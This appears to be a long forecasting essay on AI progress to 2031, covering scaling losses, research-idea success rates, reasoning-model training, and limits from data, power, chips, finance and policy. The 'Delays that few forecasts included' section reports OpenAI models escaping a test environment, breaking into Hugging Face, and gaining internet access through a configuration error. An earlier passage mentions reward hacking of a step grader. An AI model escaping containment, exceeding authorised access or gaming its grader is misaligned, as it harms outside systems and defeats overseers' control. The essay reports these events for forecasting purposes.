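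The link between losses and abilities is also uncertain. Pachocki matched them up after the abilities had appeared, and he says it was not clear in advance that they would appear at these values. The mathematical results began when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but new models usually differ from old ones in more than their pretraining. With so few examples and so much improving at once, the chart can't show how much of the change in mathematics the lower loss caused. Pachocki predicts that some transformative abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know which.

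It is also hard to predict when a model will reach that range, because the chart has no axis for computing and nobody knows the floor for this text. If methods stay the same and the loss above the floor shrinks with computing as quickly as in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 3.4 times as much computing with a floor of 0.4, and about 25 times as much with a floor of 0.6. The smaller increase might take a year and the larger one two or three, though better methods could shorten either.

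PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. Comparing different companies' models would help show how much loss determines their abilities, but this is difficult because developers use different data and tokens. Microsoft, however, has access to OpenAI's test text and divides it into tokens in the same way. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two companies' finished models have very different abilities, something this loss doesn't measure must explain the difference.

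## Why it is hard to tell which research ideas will work

Trends and scaling laws describe progress but don't explain its causes. Much of it comes from new methods, which researchers had to think of and test. For example, training models to reason made them more capable at a time when the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed.

A research idea usually has to pass four tests before it changes what leading models can do. It has to improve results in a small experiment, keep that improvement in a much larger model, work alongside everything else the developer uses, and help enough to justify the extra computing and engineering. If an idea has a 50% chance of passing each test, its overall chance is about 6%. At 40% per test the overall chance is under 3%, and at 60% it is 13%. A forecaster who is ten percentage points too optimistic or too pessimistic about every test can therefore be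 wrong about the overall chance by a factor of two.

### Small experiments

Nearly all language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers soon proposed dozens of modifications, but developers adopted few of them. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt many of these in one codebase and trained them with the same settings, using a baseline model of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the ones that did were minor changes, were developed in that same codebase, used more parameters, or ran more slowly. So an idea's success may depend on software details that its inventors did not mention. Errors in the rebuilt versions are a less likely explanation, because the group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check them, and all six who replied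 confirmed they were correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise, comparing 19 newer modifications with an unmodified baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters, and the group averaged its accuracy over 12 tests. Six modifications scored noticeably above the baseline, six noticeably below, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the gains passed a stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

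HybridNorm's gain may have been due to chance. The group estimated random variation from only three runs of the baseline. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, a difference as large as HybridNorm's would arise by chance about one time in nine. The group also didn't tune the settings for each method, so some of the methods that failed might have worked with better settings.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would have worked. A combination of two standard components made no clear difference at 1.2 billion parameters but ranked first at 3 billion. Among the methods that looked promising at the smaller size, the rankings at the two sizes were almost unrelated.

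Some ideas disappoint because they passed an early experiment by chance. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas help, and small experiments detect eight of them but also pass 5% of the 90 useless ones. On average, four or five useless ideas then pass, so over a third of the ideas that look successful don't help.

### Gains that change with scale

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means that the new method gets the same result with a third of the computing. This number needn't stay the same as models grow. If C is the amount of computing, and the loss above its floor shrinks as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, then

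gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

A developer who sees a twofold gain in a small experiment can't tell from that result whether a/b is 0.8 or 1.1. With a million times as much computing, the gain grows to about 32-fold if a/b is 0.8, but becomes a twofold loss if it is 1.1.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older design that it replaced, grew with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. They estimated by extrapolation that it was about 77 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2017. Most later refinements to the Transformer brought less than a twofold gain each, and their combined benefit hardly changed with scale.

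Better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from two changes, the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Chinchilla introduced. The rest of the 22,000 may not need explaining, because a critique they cite, Whitfill (2025), would reduce the estimate about tenfold.

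Their own figures are uncertain too, because the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla has about 2,400 times as many. But if the figures are right, the most valuable change of the period would have looked only moderately good in a small enough test. Future gains from better methods would also depend partly on continued growth in computing, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as independent.

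Gains from different improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a predicted efficiency for a modern Transformer of 21.7 times that of the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9 times. Slowness rules out still more ideas. In the 2021 comparison, Narang and colleagues found that one change to how the model calculates its output probabilities improved results but made the model almost 40% slower.

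### How reasoning models learn from checkable answers

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it did not explain the training in enough detail for others to copy it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by repeating four steps, without any human examples of reasoning.

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
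2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek calls the result the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps the training stable.

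Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, ignoring format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update strengthens everything in the correct answers, including habits that helped, such as checking earlier steps. Over 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

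If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about getting that question right. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16. That chance falls to 15% at a 1% success rate and to under 2% at 0.1%. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the training works if the correct answer is already among the model's 15 or so most likely guesses, and that it moves that answer to the top.

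DeepSeek's first experiments with the method used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The method worked once the company switched to models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary further training. Success seems to depend on whether the model can already solve some of the problems occasionally. Pretraining data probably helped too, since DeepSeek's large base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

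The idea needed a better base model, but nothing in the two early failures showed how much better. A forecaster who had seen only those failures could reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad.

### Two plausible ideas that did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward that depends only on the final answer and its format. It also tried rewarding each correct step, using a second model to grade the steps. This seems more sensible, because a model could then learn from a solution that goes wrong only at the end, but DeepSeek met three problems. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic grading may be unreliable and human grading is too slow for large-scale training. Finally, the model being trained finds ways to get high grades without reasoning well, which researchers call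 reward hacking, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computing.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. The method explores many possible continuations, estimates how promising each one is, and concentrates on the best. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, far more than the legal moves in a Go position, so the possible continuations multiply much faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the search then often settled on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train the model that estimates how promising a partial answer is.

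Both ideas had good arguments and earlier successes behind them. At least one outside team that tried to reproduce o1 in autumn 2024 worked on step-by-step rewards and trees of reasoning. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't show that either approach is unworkable, and other researchers have since built tree search into this kind of training. One company's early failure should only modestly lower an idea's estimated chances in a five-year forecast.

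DeepSeek was better at predicting the next steps for the method that had worked. R1 improved only moderately on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, scoring 49.2% against 42.0% for the company's ordinary chat model. Guo and colleagues said slow software tests had kept them from doing much reinforcement learning on such tasks, and they named ways around the delay. By the end of 2025, the best score by any company had reached 80.9%. The researchers were less confident about writing and other work without a reliable checker, where they limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred rounds to avoid reward hacking.

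### Choosing between two ideas

Experts struggled in one test to predict which research ideas would succeed, which suggests that forecasters can't simply ask them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 45 pairs of ideas from published papers and counted as better the idea that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Five experts from a group of 25 in language research judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance.

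With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%. They may also have shared little basis for their judgments. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% expected from groups of five people tossing coins. Both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper, which made the task harder. Experts may be much better at recognising hopeless ideas.

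The same study fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. The fine-tuned model got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4%) and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe such results as no better than guessing, but that may be too harsh, because each model had to choose twice, with the ideas in both orders, and contradictory answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random both times would score only 25%.

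Published pairs may contain clues that don't exist for a new idea, such as a fuller description of the paper's own method. The group checked for many such clues and found that the system relied little on them, but couldn't rule them out. The system was right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains smaller models on the same kind of comparison, using data from public leaderboards, which also leave out ideas that nobody finished testing.

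### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the results from 1 to 10. Other experts had already rated the written proposals.

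| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher on paper, but their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four ratings. The final scores don't establish that the human ideas were better, because the remaining differences could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is an old model by now, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas that current models produce.

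The finding about reviewers is likely to last longer. Human ideas kept nearly the same average rating for effectiveness after the work was done, but ratings of individual ideas before and after were only weakly related in most cases. The stable average therefore doesn't show that reviewers could pick out the good ideas. Among AI ideas, the proposals that reviewers first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others once the work was done.

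### Can AI forecast scientific results?

Models are trained on far more research than any person has read, which might help them forecast new results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built CUSP, a test with 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific results from eight fields, published between January 2024 and March 2026. They gave the test to six models and looked mainly at results published after each model's training data ended.

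The models did well at choosing which technical approach would produce a result. The best, GPT-5.4, picked the right option out of four 79% of the time. When predicting whether a stated result would happen, the six models scored between 45% and 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%, although this comparison may not be quite fair, because the models' scores are corrected for favouring one answer.

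Those yes-or-no scores are weaker evidence about foresight than they appear. Many of the false statements are altered versions of real results. For example, GPT-5.4 rejected a true statement that certain compounds would strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening side effects, and accepted an altered version saying they would not strengthen them. Picking the true version depends more on knowing how one experiment turned out than on sensing where the field is going. Several models also scored close to 50% on results from before their training data ended, so part of the difficulty must come from the questions or from recalling the results.

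All six models predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months to over two years. Some of this error comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Every result had appeared by March 2026, so the set contains no advances that took longer than expected, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to look late. One question avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the group asked when it would pass 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

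People predicted 100 AI research results better than GPT-4o did when given the same background material. They scored 73% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% on choosing the approach, compared with 40%. But GPT-4o ranked only fourth of the six models at choosing the approach, and many of the results were already public when the people answered. The researchers told participants to skip any results they recognised, but this couldn't rule out vaguer memories. Those memories may partly explain why the participants look so much better than the experts who chose between pairs of ideas, though the tasks also differ.

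### What outsiders cannot see

Most companies reveal far less about their research than DeepSeek did. It opened its models to outside reviewers for a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, which Science News calls a rarity for an AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes approaches that failed, which is unusual. Without such accounts, several companies can each spend money discovering that the same idea fails, and an outsider who sees one success can't tell whether it followed three attempts or 300. The outsider then can't judge what share of apparent successes are false, because that depends on how many ideas failed.

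Companies also keep successful methods secret, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's evidence about what was speeding up its research. They also finish models well before releasing them. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts of the FrontierMath score were more accurate after OpenAI announced o3. Staff who had seen o3's results early could have made a more accurate forecast before anyone outside the company.

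Insiders' advantage probably lasts for months, or perhaps a year or two. They know which ideas have passed the first tests at their own company, but they know little about their competitors' ideas. Many of the methods that will matter in 2031 are still untried. Insiders may also overrate a project they have spent years on.

### Forecasting an advance without naming the idea

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters go wrong by imagining better versions of today's systems. He points to a 2016 table by the researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. He thinks extending a trend works for tasks that AI can already do a little, but that for other tasks forecasters should ask how difficult the task itself is.

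As an example, Erdil estimates the chance of finding training methods as good as the human brain's by 2030. Evolution found such a method, and he reckons that physical limits kept its search below about 10^45 calculations. People had already used up to 10^30 calculations on AI. Erdil assumes that the discovery is equally likely to come at each power of ten between those figures, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

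The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needs at most 10^36 calculations, the same reasoning gives 50% before halving. Someone can use this method to put a probability on an advance without knowing how researchers will achieve it, but the resulting number is not very reliable.

Overall progress can be steady even when single ideas are unpredictable. If researchers try 50 independent ideas and each has a 6% chance of working, about three will work on average, and the chance that none does is about 4.5%. This supports confident forecasts for goals that many ideas could advance, such as cheaper training. It doesn't support them for a task that depends on one particular discovery, because success with the other ideas wouldn't solve it.

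## Bottlenecks, expected and unexpected

A research idea that works still needs chips, electricity, money and people before it changes what the leading models can do. Any of these can become a bottleneck, the input or step that limits overall progress even as the others improve. Forecasters have warned of several bottlenecks since 2022. Most were real, but developers usually overcame them sooner than forecasters expected. Some of the delays in 2026 had causes that few people had predicted.

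### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be split between them. The same arithmetic applies to any work made up of steps. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old one. Suppose a research project lasts 100 days and AI makes half the work 12 times faster, about the gain that Anthropic's staff reported from their best internal model. The other half still takes 50 days and the faster half takes about 4, so the project goes about 1.8 times faster. If AI makes 80% of the work 12 times faster, the project takes about 27 days and goes about 3.8 times faster.

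| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 12 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the 80% case, the 20 days that AI doesn't affect now make up three-quarters of the project. Doubling the speed of AI's part would raise the overall speed-up from 3.8 to only 4.3, while halving the unaffected part would raise it to 6. So from this point on, a forecaster needs to know more about the slow steps than about the AI.

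The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy might only double in size, because people still want buildings. According to economic research the essay cites, invention keeps accelerating only if every essential step is automated. If AI reads all the papers in a laboratory but a person still has to move fluids between test tubes, the pace of invention rises once and then levels off.

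The law can mislead because it assumes the work stays the same. If experiments are the slow step and analysis now takes almost no time, researchers can plan each experiment more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. In the example above, halving the number of experiments would raise the speed-up from 3.8 to 6.

The forecast depends heavily on how far one input can replace another. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation, a hundredfold increase in researchers' work makes research ten times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if only half of the work can be sped up, the same increase makes research less than twice as fast. It is hard to tell from small speed-ups which formula will describe large ones, because a twofold increase makes research 1.41 times as fast under the square-root rule and 1.33 times as fast under Amdahl's law.

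The law can also be too optimistic, because faster steps may overload the slow one, as when AI-written code piles up waiting for human review.

### Running out of text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the estimate, expecting training sets to reach the size of the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. By the time of that revision, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and papers, and that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

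The first forecast was wrong in practice, because pretraining continued and the losses of OpenAI's base models fell steeply in 2026. The second forecast has six years left.

Training text lasts longer than a forecaster might expect because the amount needed grows more slowly than the amount of computing. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 calculations uses about 41 trillion tokens. A run 400 times as large uses only 20 times as much text, or about 820 trillion tokens.

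Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the usable data. After allowing for quality and repeated use, the paper estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The 820 trillion tokens fall near the bottom of that range, so data could still become the limit by about 2030.

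Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduces the need for human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. But *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, points to signs that this training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had. If that is right, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning as well, but it would matter much less if the training creates general new abilities.

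### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

These reports are probably right that pretraining slowed down at OpenAI, because the losses it published two years later include a long flat stretch. But reasoning models supplied the gains instead, so anyone who inferred that AI progress was about to stall was wrong.

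The slowdown in pretraining also ended. Someone who concluded in 2024 that larger base models no longer brought improvements would have been right for only about a year. To make a five-year forecast from a report of an obstacle, one has to judge how long the obstacle will last and how much of overall progress it affects, and the reports contained little evidence on either.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

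In the same 2024 analysis, Epoch AI asked whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^29 calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably used. Epoch AI examined four possible limits and estimated the largest run each would allow.

| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in calculations |
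|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI training in 2024. Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through the model's layers and between chips. Developers can compensate by processing more text in parallel, but beyond a certain amount, adding more improves training little, and the remaining steps have to happen one after another.

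The power estimate began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Aluminium smelters, among the largest users of electricity today, need about one gigawatt.

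To see whether one company could get that much, the analysis assumed that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which 60 would go to uses other than AI. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would have about 8. That is only 2 more than the 6 it needs, and each assumption could easily be wrong by more than that. The analysis concluded that the run was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

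### Power and chips in late 2026

Developers are roughly on schedule. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, one of 2 × 10^29 would arrive in late 2029; if they grow 2.5-fold a year, it would arrive in early 2032. Companies reveal little about their newest models, so outsiders can't tell which rate they have followed since Grok 4.

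Power hasn't stopped AI developers from building larger data centers so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, so it reached the low end of the range forecast for a single site in 2030 about four years early. At the recent pace, the record would pass 6 gigawatts about two years later.

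Grid connections are less certain. When Amazon tried to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. In 2024, Epoch AI cited the dispute as an example of what could slow such deals. It also estimated that a company willing to pay for new power stations would need three to five years from the decision to get them. Much of the power for 2031 therefore depends on decisions companies make between now and 2028, which makes it easier to forecast than most things about AI.

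The record for computing at a single site has grown even faster than power, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. It rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. The two growth rates imply that computing per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had assumed 1.28-fold a year from better chips, plus a one-time doubling from less precise arithmetic.

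The worldwide supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reports. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other companies also supply chips, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that the total computing power of shipped chips that Broadcom makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

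The 2024 analysis named two bottlenecks in chip production, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits next to the processor) and advanced packaging (which joins the two). Memory makers have since been among the main beneficiaries of the boom. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos* cites estimates that Nvidia and the memory maker Micron produced a third of the profit growth of the 500 largest US listed companies in the third quarter of 2026. Such profits suggest memory is scarce, but they also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

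Users have already felt a shortage of computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while demand for its coding assistant surged. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%.

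The number of chips alone is a poor predictor of output. Epoch AI estimates that in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The difference came from better use of the same chips.

### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in January. Only Microsoft lowered its plan in October, cutting it by $5 billion because, it said, other companies were late in delivering capacity. This suggests a shortage of finished data centres rather than of money.

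This spending isn't directly comparable with the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed by July, because the equipment lasts for years and also runs advertising systems and other customers' software. If it lasts five years, $730 billion of equipment costs about $146 billion a year before electricity and interest. The revenue is already a substantial fraction of that, but it would have to keep growing quickly to justify the spending.

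Cash is a more immediate problem. Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

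Lenders were nervous by late November, when bonds that the cloud company CoreWeave had issued in April were trading at 72 cents on the dollar. In August, Epoch AI had studied how Anthropic pays for its computing and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The evidence for that judgment looks weaker after the autumn, though the companies' plans for 2026 have hardly changed. Spending in 2027 will be a much better test of whether financing is an obstacle.

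### Delays that few forecasts included

The limits Epoch AI identified in 2024 were all physical, but OpenAI later slowed its work because of a security incident. In July 2026, its models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI delayed some development and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

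A second, broader pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. After repairs, the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes.

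| What OpenAI held back | Length of the delay |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, after the July incident | Two weeks |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the cancellation |

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It said in late September that the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. Reuters had reported that OpenAI planned to release the earlier version in October, so users got a new model two and a half to seven weeks late.

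The model they got was also better than GPT-6 Astra, which they already had. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and they can't show whether the model would have been even better without the delay. But there is no sign of a lasting setback.

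The two training pauses add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for that long, a time horizon that doubles every four months would be about 13% shorter, a difference too small for METR to detect. Staff could also do other work during the pauses, and the first pause covered only some of the training.

Repeated pauses would matter more. Both pauses came within about three months. If pauses took up 25 days of every quarter, that would be 27% of the time, or well over a year over five years. A forecaster would have to decide whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem or whether more capable agents will keep finding new ways out. The September tests offer some support for both views. The agents found serious flaws, but OpenAI says they found no easy route to the internet that its monitoring would have missed.

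An unexpected threat to AI financing came in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal. Nvidia lends to and invests in many of the companies that buy its chips, so his resignation put their funding at risk. *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 13.6%. According to thezvi, Huang returned within two weeks, after President Trump intervened. Forecasters could hardly have predicted the resignation, but they could have known that much of the industry's financing depended on one company.

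Governments can also slow development, in more ways than forecasters can easily list. US rules already bar companies from selling the most advanced chips to China, though Chinese firms can still rent them remotely. The ban may help explain why a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has, by Epoch AI's estimate, only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. These restrictions hold back Chinese developers more than they slow the best models.

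The Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections in November, including in states that oppose new data centres, made investors fear tighter rules on construction. Any effect would be delayed, because work has already begun on most sites that will open in the next year or two. When a state refuses permits, some projects also move elsewhere. A national limit on training would be far more serious and could last for years, but there is no past case from which to estimate its probability.

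### Whether growth can continue to 2031

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing faster than the world's supply has grown, which they can do only while other users still have a large share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's supply triples, they reach about 80% within five years. If the world's supply grows 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has, they reach that share by early 2029.

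After that, their growth can't exceed the world's. Sustaining a fourfold annual increase would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

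The number of researchers can't keep multiplying either. If a company with 2,000 research staff doubled that number every year, it would have 64,000 after five years, and its competitors would be looking for people with the same training. AI agents could take over much of the researchers' work, as they may be starting to do at Anthropic. But replacing people with agents would increase demand for computing power, which is also scarce.

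Computing power can keep growing after spending on chips levels off. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips, about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, grows 2.6-fold in both 2026 and 2027, and spending then stays at its 2027 level. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues and the old chips keep running, the stock still rises from 135 million at the end of 2027 to about 570 million at the end of 2030. A company with a fifth of the stock would then have over 100 million, and Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that the largest training run would use about that many. Its forecast for chips could therefore come true even if the investment boom ended in 2027.

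In that example, the stock grows by 80% in the first year of flat spending and by about half in the third. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar pattern, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It estimates that another increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If AI hasn't reached the crucial abilities before the slowdown, they might be decades away. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organisation that focuses on risks from AI, also expected bottlenecks by 2030, but thought human-level AI could arrive before them.

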